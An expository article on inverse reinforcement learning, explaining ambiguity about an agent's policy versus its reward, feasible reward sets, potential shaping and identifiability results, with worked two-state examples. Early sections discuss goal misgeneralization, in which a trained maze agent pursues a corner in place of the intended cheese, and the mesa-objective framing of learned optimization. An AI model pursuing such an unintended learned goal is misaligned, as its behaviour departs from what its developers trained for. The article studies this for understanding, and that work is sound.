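# Inferring an Agent's Goals from Its Behaviour: Ambiguity about the Policy and Ambiguity about the Reward

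## What is the difference between knowing what an agent does and knowing what it wants?

Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour means watching someone or something act and working out what it is trying to achieve. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives examples from several fields, including a labour economist who wants to recover workers' preferences from their choices between job offers, and an engineer who watches expert pilots fly a helicopter and wants a score that a machine could maximise to fly the same way. In machine learning, the problem is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because it reverses reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward and searches for behaviour that collects a lot of it.

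An observer who infers an agent's goals from its behaviour is uncertain about both what the agent would do in situations nobody has watched and what it wants. These uncertainties are easy to confuse, but the second can remain even when the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

### A mouse, a cheese and a corner

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to steer a mouse through computer-generated mazes and rewarded it for reaching a piece of cheese. In the original version of the game the cheese lies at a random spot. They changed the game so that, during training, the cheese always lay in the upper right corner. A mouse that is after cheese and a mouse that is after the upper right corner then make the same moves in every training maze. (When the experimenters later moved the cheese, their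 mouse went to the corner. Suppose for now that nobody has moved it.)

The mouse in the maze illustrates the basic terms. A *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here means the layout of the walls and the positions of the cheese and the mouse. An *action* is something the agent can do, such as taking one step to the left. The *transition rule* gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. In a plain maze, a step to the left moves the mouse one square to the left unless a wall is in the way, but on an icy floor the result would be partly random. States, actions and the transition rule together make up the *environment*, which does not include a goal. Amin and Singh (2016) use the word in much the same way in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where an environment is a Markov decision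 process (the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions) without its reward.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For the mouse one can picture it as an arrow on every square of every maze. A *reward function* scores states, or states together with actions, or whole transitions from one state to the next. The cheese reward is 1 when the mouse steps onto the cheese and 0 otherwise; the corner reward is 1 when the mouse steps into the upper right corner and 0 otherwise. The usual model of an agent has it maximise the *discounted return*, which adds up all future rewards and counts later ones for less:

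G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward on the first step, r₁ on the second, and so on, while γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and the game ends at the cheese, a route that gets there on the fifth step has a return of 0.9⁴, about 0.66, and one that takes eight steps has a return of 0.9⁷, about 0.48, so the mouse does better to take the shorter route. The *value function* gives the return that the agent can expect from each state onward. For a mouse that always takes the shortest route, the value is 1 when the cheese is one step away, 0.9 at two steps, and 0.81 at three.

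To connect the reward to what the agent does, we need an assumption called the *behavioural model*. The simplest model is exact optimality, where the agent always picks an action with the highest expected return. In softer models, the agent can make mistakes, but better actions are more probable than worse ones. Whether a reward fits a policy depends on which model we assume. The examples that follow assume exact optimality because it keeps the arithmetic simple.

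### Ambiguity about the policy

*Policy-level ambiguity* arises when several policies match everything the observer has seen but differ in states the observer has not seen. Suppose the observer has seen the agent act in a set D of states. Two policies π₁ and π₂ fit these observations equally well if π₁(a|s) = π₂(a|s) for every action a and every state s in D, but they are different policies if the equation fails at some state outside D.

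In the mouse's record, every state in D has the cheese in the upper right corner. If the cheese is moved to the lower left, the policies that fit the record can behave differently: one goes to the cheese, another goes to the upper right corner, and others shuffle on the spot. Policies can also differ when the cheese stays in place, because a mouse could have memorised a string of turns for each training maze and be lost in a new one. Langosco and colleagues note that reinforcement learning tends to produce this kind of memorisation when the training levels vary too little. The record can have gaps even in familiar mazes. If the mouse always starts from the same square and follows the same route, the record doesn't show what it would do in a dead end off that route.

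More observation can reduce uncertainty about what an agent does, but only in states the agent visits. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) estimate the probability of an action in a state by dividing the number of visits on which the agent took that action by the total number of visits to the state. This estimate converges to the true probability if the agent keeps returning to the state. If the agent never visits the state, the fraction is zero over zero and gives no estimate. For example, more runs through the training mazes would not show what the mouse does when the cheese is in the lower left, because the cheese is never there during training.

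### Ambiguity about the reward

Now suppose the observer knows the correct arrow for every square in the training mazes, including squares the mouse never steps on. There is still *reward-level ambiguity* if several reward functions fit this policy in the given environment. Let OPT(E, R) be the set of policies that are optimal in environment E under reward R. Then R₁ and R₂ are both candidates if the policy π is in both OPT(E, R₁) and OPT(E, R₂). The cheese reward and the corner reward both meet this condition. Watching the mouse longer in the same mazes cannot show which reward is right, because the observer already knows the whole policy there.

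The two functions in this pair give the same numbers on every square of the training mazes and differ only in mazes where the cheese lies elsewhere. The ambiguity also arises between rewards that differ on squares the observer can see. Amin and Singh draw a small grid in which the agent walks to a square x by a shortest path from wherever it starts. Perhaps x is the only square with any reward. Or perhaps another square, y, carries a smaller reward, and the agent passes through y whenever it can do so without lengthening its trip to x. The two rewards differ at y, but the policy in the drawing is optimal for both. At the extreme, an agent with the same reward everywhere has no reason to prefer any action, so every policy is optimal for it and a constant reward fits any observed behaviour. The size of the set of fitting rewards can be worked out exactly, and it depends on the behavioural model.

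### How one ambiguity turns into the other

If the walls in the grid are moved, x and y can lie in different directions. In one of Amin and Singh's further layouts, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding after all. In another, the agent turns out to prefer y when x is at least eleven steps away and y is at most four. Similarly, when the cheese is in the lower left of the mouse's maze, the cheese reward and the corner reward call for different policies. An observer who could not choose between the two rewards in the old mazes therefore cannot predict what the mouse will do in the new one just by assuming that it acts optimally. Seeing the mouse run in the new maze would let the observer rule out one of the two rewards.

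Whether an observer is uncertain about the mouse's policy or its reward therefore depends on which mazes count as part of the environment, even though the mouse is the same. If the environment includes mazes with the cheese anywhere, the complete policy covers mazes with the cheese in the lower left. The cheese reward and the corner reward lead to different behaviour in those mazes, so an observer who can't tell which reward the mouse has is missing part of its policy. If the environment includes only the training mazes, the two rewards share a policy, and the same uncertainty is ambiguity about the reward.

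The distinction between knowing what an agent does and knowing what it wants matters for some pairs of goals but not for others. Amin and Singh point out that rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) on the same four states have the same optimal policies in every possible environment, since the second is the first minus 1, divided by 3. The difference does not affect any prediction about the agent's behaviour either, so it is hard to see what an observer would lose by not knowing which reward the agent has. However the distinction is drawn, one can compute the policy from a reward, an environment and a behavioural model, up to ties between equally good actions. One cannot compute the reward from the policy in the same way, because many rewards lead to the same policy.

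"Policy-level" and "reward-level" are descriptive labels, not established terms. The closest published distinction is from Cao and colleagues, who distinguish between estimating a policy from observed actions and inferring rewards from a known policy. Amin and Singh instead describe two kinds of ambiguity about the reward. *Representational* unidentifiability covers constant rewards and changes of unit or baseline, which no experiment can remove. *Experimental* unidentifiability covers rewards that cannot be told apart using the environments tried so far.

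### Three things that people call "the reward"

Someone who asks for the mouse's reward could mean any of three things.

The *training reward* is the signal that programmers use to adjust the network, in this case given for reaching cheese. It is known because someone wrote it into the code. An *inferred reward* is a function that an observer proposes to explain the behaviour. The agent may also have a goal of its own, and all three can differ. The programmers rewarded reaching cheese, but an observer who saw the agent only in the training mazes might infer a reward for reaching the corner, and the network might contain neither goal, only a set of reflexes that work well in mazes.

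*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three objectives. The *base objective* is the criterion by which training selects among possible systems. The *behavioural objective* is what the system's behaviour appears to optimise or, more formally, what perfect inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would recover from that behaviour. If the trained system works by searching through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well, the *mesa-objective* is the criterion it uses to score them.

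A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer chose a shape that does so, and the cap is not trying to do anything. We can still write down a behavioural objective for it that gives a reward of 1 for whatever the cap does and 0 for anything else. The cap is perfectly optimal for this reward, but we learn nothing from that. The same construction works for a brick, a mouse or a person. Finding a reward that fits an agent's behaviour is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the agent has a goal.

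Calling it *the* objective that perfect IRL would recover is a little loose, since even a perfect inversion of a complete policy generally leaves a set of rewards. For the mouse in its training mazes, that set would include both cheese and corner. The definition of the mesa-objective is demanding because it requires an explicit internal search. A network might pursue cheese quite flexibly without one, and Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. The distinction between the three senses seems worth keeping even for a reader who doubts that account of goals.

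Langosco and colleagues call the training reward the intended objective, and the reward that the agent appears to optimise in a new environment its behavioural objective. They caution that labels for the behavioural objective, such as "go to the upper right corner", are hypotheses and that other objectives may explain the same runs. They also note that the ambiguity facing an observer has a counterpart in training. In the corner mazes, a cheese-seeking policy and a corner-seeking policy earn exactly the same training reward, so the reward does not favour either one. Which policy emerges must depend on something else, such as which is easier for the network to learn.

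### Where the problem comes from, and why imitation is easier than prediction

Control engineers posed the inverse problem decades before machine learning researchers took it up. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in the RAND memorandum *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, asked which criterion "function or functions" would lead to a given optimal policy under given constraints. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, asked for *all* the performance indices under which a given control law is optimal, and gave a full analysis for linear systems with a single control variable and quadratic losses. Neither expected a unique answer. In the 1970s, as Cao and colleagues recount, economists took up a related question when they tried to recover utility functions from people's choices.

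The name "inverse reinforcement learning" and the machine-learning version of the problem go back to a three-page abstract, Russell (1998), *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Cao and colleagues credit it with the observation that the problem is ill-posed, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. The first algorithms followed in Ng and Russell (2000), *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Two of their three algorithms assume that the observer knows the entire policy, and the third handles what they call the more realistic case, in which the observer has only a finite set of trajectories. In every case, they found a large set of rewards for which the observed policy is optimal. They chose the reward that most sharply distinguishes the observed policy from suboptimal ones. This rule is sensible, but it does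 not guarantee that the chosen reward is the agent's actual reward.

Econometricians had meanwhile been studying the same question under the name dynamic discrete choice. Kang proves that the standard model in that field and the most common modern form of inverse reinforcement learning are the same probabilistic model. Neither field has resolved the ambiguity, and a survey of both, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still describes the problem as ill-posed.

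According to that survey, Ng and Russell had two uses for an inferred reward. It could serve as part of a model of how humans and animals learn, or it could help an engineer build an agent that behaves well in some domain. The second use sometimes doesn't require inferring the reward. Someone who wants a second mouse to run the training mazes as the first one does can copy the arrows, whether the first mouse was after cheese or corners. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) use driving as an example of a task that people can demonstrate but whose trade-offs they find hard to write down. They treat the driver's unknown reward as a weighted sum of known features and use IRL as a step towards learning the task. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) state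 more generally that any reward with the same optimal policies as the true one is enough to compute an optimal policy.

Predicting what an agent will do in a changed environment requires more than its old policy, since a set of arrows for the old mazes has no entry for a maze with the cheese in the lower left. Economists call this difficulty the Lucas critique, after an argument that Robert Lucas published in 1976. People's decision rules depend on their circumstances, so when a government changes the circumstances, the rules change too, and a forecasting model built on the old rules goes wrong. Cao and colleagues conclude that in IRL it is often not enough to find some reward that matches the observed policy, because only the specific reward that the agent faces supports valid predictions elsewhere. Taken literally, this is slightly too strong, since a reward in different units would predict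 just as well. The forecaster needs a reward that agrees with the true one about what is optimal in the new environment, and whether the old behaviour is enough to find one depends on which rewards are consistent with that behaviour.

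## If we knew an agent's whole policy, which rewards would still fit?

Suppose an observer knows exactly what an agent does in every state, how the environment responds, and how the agent turns a reward into behaviour. Only the reward is then uncertain. Researchers call the set of rewards that still fit the *feasible set*. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) defines one such set for each of the three common behavioural models in inverse reinforcement learning. All three sets are infinite, but some constrain the reward much more tightly than others.

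### Exactly optimal agents

Suppose an environment has two states, A and B, and two actions. "Stay" keeps the agent where it is and "switch" moves it to the other state. The discount factor γ is 0.5. The agent always switches in A and stays in B, so it goes to B and remains there. For now, we assume that the reward depends only on the state, with values R(A) and R(B).

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterised all the state rewards for which a given policy is optimal. The agent collects the reward of its current state whatever it does, so its action matters only through the state it reaches next. An optimal agent must therefore choose an action that leads to at least as much expected value as any alternative. Oh's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the condition this way from the definition of optimality.

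To write it for any number of states, let a₁ stand for whatever action the agent takes in each state. Let P_a₁ be the table of transition probabilities under that action, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state, and let P_a be the same table for some other action a. If V lists the values of the states, optimality requires P_a₁V ≥ P_aV in every row. The values themselves depend on the reward through V = R + γP_a₁V, which gives V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Substituting this for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

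(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

The formula is easiest to read from the right. R lists the rewards, and the inverse matrix turns them into long-run values for an agent that keeps following its policy. The bracket on the left then compares where the agent's own action leads with where the alternative leads.

In the two-state environment, a₁ leads to B from both states and the alternative leads to A from both. The value of B is R(B) + 0.5V(B), which equals 2R(B), and the value of A is R(A) + R(B). Every inequality then reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A). For A and B respectively, rewards of (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (−5, 100) all fit. The agent may like B or dislike A, slightly or intensely.

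Rewards of (3, 3) also fit, as constant rewards always do. If every state has the same reward c, every state has the same value c/(1 − γ), so the left-hand side of the condition is zero. An observer could exclude constant rewards by requiring strict inequalities, but a reward that favours B by a millionth would still fit.

The set grows further if rewards can depend on actions, because it then includes rewards like the bottle cap's, which are zero except for the action the agent takes in each state. Giving the same positive reward for each of those actions always works. Cao and colleagues allow any positive amounts, which is slightly too broad if the amounts can differ between states. For example, if switching in A earned 1,000 and staying in B earned 1, an agent in B would do better to return to A and collect the 1,000 again.

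### Soft-optimal agents

A soft-optimal agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. In each state the bonus is λH, where H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s) is the *entropy* of the agent's choice. Entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. λ sets how much reward the agent will give up for randomness, and as λ shrinks to zero the agent becomes exactly optimal. Kang explains that econometricians derive the same choice probabilities by assuming that the agent always picks the best option, but that small random influences on its payoffs, which the observer cannot see, change which option is best.

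Let f(s,a) be the reward for taking action a in state s. The total value of that action is Q(s,a) = f(s,a) + γE[V(s')], where s' is the next state, E stands for the average over possible next states, and V now includes future randomness bonuses. The agent's best policy is

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ), with V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ)

where the sum runs over the actions. Better actions have higher probability, every action has some probability, and V(s) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and moving the reward to one side gives

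f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γE[v(s')] + v(s)

with v equal to the agent's value function V. Every reward that fits the policy must therefore have this form.

Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues says that the converse also holds. An observer can choose *any* function v from states to numbers, and the formula will return a reward that produces the policy π and has v as its value function. To see why, choose some v, compute f, and let V be the true value function for that f. Write g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ for the gap between them. Putting f into the equation for V gives

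exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a|s) exp(γE[g(s')])

At the state where g is largest, the right-hand side is an average of terms that are at most exp(γ max g), so max g ≤ γ max g. Since γ is less than 1, the largest gap cannot be positive. The same argument at the state where g is smallest shows that the smallest gap cannot be negative. The gap is therefore zero everywhere, so V equals v and the agent's policy is π.

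Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk numbers. The policy has only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves n free numbers, the values v(s), one for each state. Raising v by the same amount c in every state adds (1 − γ)c to every reward, which doesn't change what the agent does in any environment that never ends. The other n − 1 numbers determine how good the states are compared with one another.

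Economists had this result first, and Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving it in 2002 for the econometric version of the model. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, where the observer also learns nothing about rewards for events with probability zero.

### Two rewards behind one policy

In the example with states A and B, the agent is now soft-optimal with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5. It switches in A with probability 0.8 and stays in B with probability 0.8. The reward has four numbers and the policy has only two independent probabilities, so the observer can choose v(A) and v(B) freely.

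Setting v(A) and v(B) to zero leaves f(s,a) = log π(a|s). This is the *flat reward*, because both states are equally valuable under it. Setting v(A) = 0 and v(B) = 2 gives a *B-favouring reward*. It subtracts γ × 2 = 1 from the flat reward for any action that leads to B, and adds 2 for any action the agent takes in B.

| State and action | Flat reward, v = (0, 0) | B-favouring reward, v = (0, 2) |
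|---|---|---|
| A, stay | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| A, switch | −0.22 | −0.22 − 1 = −1.22 |
| B, stay | −0.22 | −0.22 − 1 + 2 = 0.78 |
| B, switch | −1.61 | −1.61 + 2 = 0.39 |

Both rewards produce the same policy. Under the B-favouring reward, switching in A is worth −1.22 + 0.5 × 2 = −0.22 in total, and staying is worth −1.61. The exponentials of these numbers are 0.8 and 0.2, so switching is four times as likely as staying. In B, staying is worth 1.78 and switching 0.39. The difference is again 1.39, so staying is four times as likely as switching.

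The two rewards describe rather different agents. With the flat reward, the agent likes switching in A and staying in B for their own sake and doesn't care where it ends up. With the B-favouring reward, it gets more in B whatever it does there. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes the logarithm of the policy as a particularly simple choice among the rewards that fit. Popular maximum-entropy methods implicitly make the same choice, since, as Cao and colleagues note, they in effect assume a constant value function and so treat the agent as if it cared only about immediate reward.

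If the two actions in A swap effects, "stay" moves the agent to B and "switch" keeps it in A. Each reward stays attached to the same state and action as before. An agent with the flat reward still values both states equally, so it doesn't matter where the actions lead, and it chooses "switch" in A with probability 0.80. For an agent with the B-favouring reward, the new state values are about −0.23 for A and 1.96 for B. In A, "stay" is then worth −0.63 and "switch" −1.34, so the agent chooses "switch" with probability of about 0.33. An observer who knew the old policy perfectly therefore still cannot tell which action is more likely in the new environment.

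Outside knowledge can determine the free numbers. Econometricians often assume that they know the reward for one *anchor action* in each state. Kang's example is the economist John Rust's well-known study of bus engines, where the model includes the cost of replacing an engine, so it does not have to be estimated from the data. With one known reward per state, there are as many equations as unknowns. If "switch" has a reward of 0 in both states of our two-state example, the equations give v(A) = 1.37 and v(B) = 2.29, and "stay" must have a reward of −0.92 in A and 0.92 in B. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes an alternative in which it is enough to know some policy whose expected reward is zero in every state.

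Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, because it doesn't limit the preferences that the model can represent. But whether the anchor is true matters for predictions. After the exchange in A, the anchored reward gives "switch" a probability of about 0.58, which matches the prediction of neither of the other two rewards. An observer who sets a reward to zero for convenience is therefore making a claim about how the agent would behave elsewhere. The same caution applies to any rule for picking one reward from the set, such as the least-squares rule in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), because the rule adds no information about the agent that the policy lacked.

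### Three ways to change a reward without changing behaviour

Ng and Russell let the reward depend on the state, and Cao and colleagues let it depend on the state and action. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that both choices hide some of the ambiguity, and that it becomes visible when the reward R(s,a,s') can also depend on the next state. Skalse and colleagues use rewards of this form to catalogue what different kinds of data can determine, and they describe each result by a set of transformations. Data determine the reward *up to* a set of transformations if two rewards produce the same data exactly when some transformation in the set turns one into the other.

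**Potential shaping** assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and changes the reward to

R₂(s,a,s') = R₁(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Along any path, each step adds a potential that the next step subtracts, so over an endless path only −Φ(s₀) is left, where s₀ is the starting state. All paths from the same start therefore gain or lose the same amount, and their ranking doesn't change. The B-favouring reward is a shaped version of the flat one, with a potential of 0 in A and −2 in B.

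In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that shaping preserves the optimal policy in every environment. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, the only other transformation guaranteed to preserve it is multiplying the reward by a positive number. The flat and B-favouring rewards led to different predictions after the exchange in A because the table above attaches rewards to states and actions. The −1 for switching in A was an adjustment for arriving in B, but it stayed with "switch" after the exchange, when "switch" no longer led to B. If the adjustment had depended on the state the agent actually reached, it would have moved to "stay", and both rewards would have led to a probability of 0.80 for "switch".

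**Redistribution over successor states** changes how much the agent gets for each possible result of an action while keeping the average the same:

E[R₂(s,a,s')] = E[R₁(s,a,s')] for every state s and action a

Suppose a mouse that steps on an icy floor is equally likely to land on the left or right square. A reward of 1 for either square has the same average as a reward of 2 for the left and 0 for the right. The mouse can't choose where it lands, so it behaves the same under both rewards. Results that never happen don't affect the average, so their rewards can be anything. In the original two-state environment, "stay" never takes the agent from A to B, so the reward for that transition could be a million. After the exchange, "stay" makes exactly that transition. Skalse and colleagues use this freedom to prove that a reward learned in one environment may be essentially unconstrained in another.

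**Optimality-preserving transformations** include both of these and many others. R₂ is such a transformation of R₁ if there is a function Ψ that gives a number to each state and satisfies

E[R₂(s,a,s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly when a is an optimal action under R₁. Here Ψ plays the part of a new value function. One can choose it freely, set the rewards of the optimal actions so that they reach Ψ(s) exactly, and let every other action fall short by any amount. For example, lowering the reward for an action that an optimal agent never takes, from −1 to −1,000, leaves the optimal policy as it was.

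### What each kind of data determines

Two agents in the catalogue are noisy. The *maximum-causal-entropy* agent is the soft-optimal agent described above. The *Boltzmann-rational* agent also takes better actions more often, but it judges each action as if it would act perfectly from the next step onward, ignoring its own future mistakes. Despite this difference, the two policies leave the same ambiguity about the reward.

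The catalogue also covers *trajectory comparisons*, in which a person looks at two sequences of states and actions and chooses the better one. In the noisy version, the probability of choosing sequence 2 over sequence 1 is exp(βG₂)/(exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)), where G₁ and G₂ are the sequences' discounted returns and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. In the noiseless version, the person always ranks the sequences correctly.

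| What the observer knows completely | The reward is determined up to |
|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | Optimality-preserving transformations |
| The policy of a Boltzmann-rational agent | Potential shaping and redistribution over successor states |
| The policy of a maximum-causal-entropy agent | Potential shaping and redistribution over successor states |
| Noisy comparisons of all possible sequences, including partial ones | Any change to transitions that cannot happen |
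| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories from the starting states | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states, and any change to transitions the agent cannot reach |
| Preferences between lotteries over complete trajectories | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states, multiplication by a positive number, and any change to transitions the agent cannot reach |

The first row assumes that the agent shows every optimal action, including ties. The comparison rows look surprisingly favourable, especially the one for partial sequences, where the data determine the reward of every transition that can occur. This works because partial sequences include single steps and even an empty sequence, whose return is zero. If β is 1 and a person prefers some step to the empty sequence 73% of the time, the reward for that step must be 1. It is hard to imagine people giving meaningful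 answers to such questions. Complete trajectories are closer to what a person could judge, but comparisons between them cannot detect shaping, because it changes all their returns by the same amount.

The ambiguity of noiseless comparisons depends on the environment, so they don't have a single entry. For partial sequences, Skalse and colleagues prove only bounds on this ambiguity. The comparisons never determine the scale of the reward, and in some environments they determine only the order of the rewards and which are positive, negative or zero.

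### Why a noisy agent reveals more than a perfect one

It seems natural that mistakes should make an agent harder to understand. In this setting they help, provided that the agent makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. An exactly optimal agent that prefers one action to another by 0.01 behaves just like one that prefers it by 1,000. For a soft-optimal agent,

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s))

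so an observer who knows λ can compute how much better action a is than action b. In the two-state example, the agent takes one action four times as often as the other, and log 4 gives a difference of 1.39.

The feasible sets can be compared directly if we write any reward that fits an optimal policy as

f(s,a) = Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(s')] − d(s,a)

Here d(s,a) is the amount by which action a falls short of the best one. It is zero for an optimal action and can be any positive number for the others. Cao and colleagues' formula for a soft-optimal agent has the same form, but replaces d(s,a) with −λ log π(a|s), which the observer can read from the policy. In the two-state environment, a perfect agent's policy leaves two values of Ψ and two shortfalls undetermined, so all four reward numbers can vary, subject only to inequalities. A soft-optimal agent's policy leaves only the two values of Ψ undetermined.

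Noise makes comparisons between trajectories more informative in the same way. Suppose a player has one move in a game, and can take a sure reward of 2 or toss a coin for 3 or nothing. The sure reward is better, since the toss is worth 1.5 on average. Changing the 3 to a 10 would make the toss better but leave the ranking of the three results the same. An observer therefore can't tell the two games apart if a person always ranks the results correctly, but if the person sometimes makes mistakes, and makes fewer when the gap between two rewards is larger, the observer can infer the size of the gap from how often the mistakes occur.

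Skalse and colleagues stress that this advantage depends on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. An agent that takes the best action nine times out of ten and otherwise picks at random makes serious and minor mistakes equally often, so an observer can't infer the size of its preferences from its errors. Even with the right kind of noise, large differences are hard to measure. If λ is 1 and one action is better than another by 14, the agent takes the worse one less than once in a million choices. An observer who doesn't know λ can recover the differences only as multiples of λ.

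### What assumptions about the reward can add

Another way to narrow the set is to assume that the reward has a simple structure. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study soft-optimal agents that act for a fixed number of steps and whose reward can change between steps. A changing reward makes the ambiguity worse, because each state then has a free number at every step. Their experiments use a grid of 25 cells with five actions and 50 steps, so the reward consists of 6,250 numbers. Of these, 1,250 remain free even if the observer knows the policy at every step.

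One of their assumptions is that the reward seldom changes, which is a form of *sparsity*. A reward that stays the same over time helps because the agent's behaviour still varies as the deadline approaches. If the reward could change at every step, the observer could explain any such variation as a change in the reward. On the last step, the probabilities of the actions depend only on immediate rewards, because there is no future. One step earlier, they also depend on which state is better to be in for the last step. If the agents in the two-state example had a deadline with no reward after it, and if they were in A on the last step, the one with the flat reward would switch with probability 0.80 and the one with the B-favouring reward with probability 0.60. Cao and colleagues prove that, with a deadline and a known final reward, an observer can recover a reward that stays the same throughout,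 up to a constant, if the actions lead the agent through the states in sufficiently varied ways.

The algorithm of Shehab and colleagues works backwards from the deadline. It extends an interval for as long as one unchanging reward can explain the policy, then starts a new interval. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of reward changes and runs in polynomial time, so the computation stays manageable as the problem grows. Given the exact policy, the algorithm found all five changes in each of ten randomly generated rewards. When the policy was estimated from eight million trajectories, it again found every change, but it found an average of only 3.5 with one million trajectories and 1.1 with 200,000. The proof doesn't rule out other rewards with equally few changes, and the agent's own reward may have changed more often.

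Shehab and colleagues also assume that the reward is always a weighted sum of a few *features*, such as being at home or being near water, and that only the weights change over time. The observer doesn't need to know the features. If we arrange the rewards in a table with one column per step, the table has low *rank*, meaning that every column is a weighted sum of the same few columns. Finding the lowest-rank table that fits the policy is computationally hard, so they minimise the nuclear norm, a standard substitute that is easier to compute.

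In a test with one feature for home and one for water, the method's output closely matched both, but only after the experimenters aligned it with the true features. Low rank doesn't distinguish an agent with separate weights for home and water from one with weights for their sum and their difference. Both descriptions give the same total reward, so the remaining ambiguity doesn't affect predictions.

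The experimenters then used the recovered reward to predict behaviour in a grid with added barriers. They scored each prediction by the log-likelihood of the behaviour that the true reward produced (closer to zero is better). The true reward scored −1.2495 and the recovered reward −1.2516. Two older methods scored −1.3236 and −1.3546, both worse than keeping the policy from the old grid, which scored −1.2851. In another grid, where some cells tended to trap the agent, the recovered reward again came closest to the true one. In these tests, the method had the exact policy, and the true reward did consist of two features. For an agent whose reward lacks that structure, the method would still return a reward that fits the old policy perfectly, so a perfect fit does not show that the reward has the assumed structure.

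## What can be learned when only some of the behaviour is seen?

An observer seldom knows an agent's whole policy. Observers usually have a set of *trajectories*, records of the states the agent visited and the actions it took there, which show the policy only in those states. How much of the policy they show depends partly on whether the agent makes mistakes, because mistakes take it to states that a perfect agent avoids.

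### States the agent never visits

A soft-optimal agent gives every action some probability, so over enough runs it visits every state it can reach from its starting states. With unlimited runs, an observer can recover its policy in all of those states. Skalse and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.4) that the runs then determine the reward up to potential shaping, redistribution over successor states, and any change to *unreachable* transitions, which no run from a starting state can include. Knowing the whole policy would remove only the last of these ambiguities.

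That result depends heavily on having unlimited runs. Suppose a mouse reaches a junction where turning into a side room is worth 10 less than going ahead, and λ is 1. The mouse enters the room about once in 22,000 runs, so an observer needs about 22 million runs to see it do so a thousand times.

An exactly optimal mouse never enters the room. Theorem 3.6 of Skalse and colleagues covers this case, for an agent that shows every optimal action in the states it visits. The reward must meet the earlier condition for optimality-preserving transformations, but the best actions must match the agent's actions only in the states it visits. In any other state, the best actions can be any set with at least one action in it.

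The runs therefore constrain rewards in unvisited states only weakly. Suppose that going ahead at the junction earns 1 and ends the game, and γ is 0.9. If stepping into the side room earns nothing, being in the room must be worth less than 1/0.9, about 1.11, or the mouse would have gone in. But the room could be worth 100 if stepping through its door earns less than −89. The runs show only that the door and the room together are worth less than going ahead. If someone puts the mouse in the room, it may walk straight out if it finds the room dull, but it will stay if it loves the room and hates the door.

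A small estimated error doesn't rule out this kind of ignorance. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* counts a reward as compatible if its policy matches the expert's in the states that the expert visits, and weights errors in the reward by how often the expert visits each state and takes each action there. If a reward is wrong by 10 on one step in 10,000 and right everywhere else, its mean squared error is only 0.01. The measure is therefore a poor guide to the reward in the side room, though it is sensible for someone who will use the reward where the expert already goes.

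### Separating the two ambiguities

The theory of soft-optimal agents allows an exact separation between what the observer cannot infer and what the observer has not seen. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers agents that act for T steps, with a reward that may differ from step to step, and asks what happens if we add some function h to the reward. Its identifiability theorem has two parts:

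- The agent's policy stays the same in every state exactly when h is a shaping term, hₜ(s,a) = ψₜ(s) − E[ψₜ₊₁(s')], with ψ equal to zero after the last step.
- The distribution of the agent's runs stays the same exactly when h is a shaping term plus a function that is zero except on state-action pairs that occur with probability zero.

These changes don't affect the runs because shaping, as before, changes every policy's score by the same amount, and the agent never collects any reward from the other function. For the converse, suppose two rewards lead to the same runs. Then the two agents have the same probability of choosing each action that occurs, so the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is zero. Writing this logarithm in terms of rewards and values shows that the rewards differ by a shaping term at every step that can occur in a run.

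Every soft-optimal agent gives every action some probability, so the state-action pairs that never occur depend on the starting states and the transition rule, not on the reward. An observer who knows the environment can therefore identify these pairs before watching the agent.

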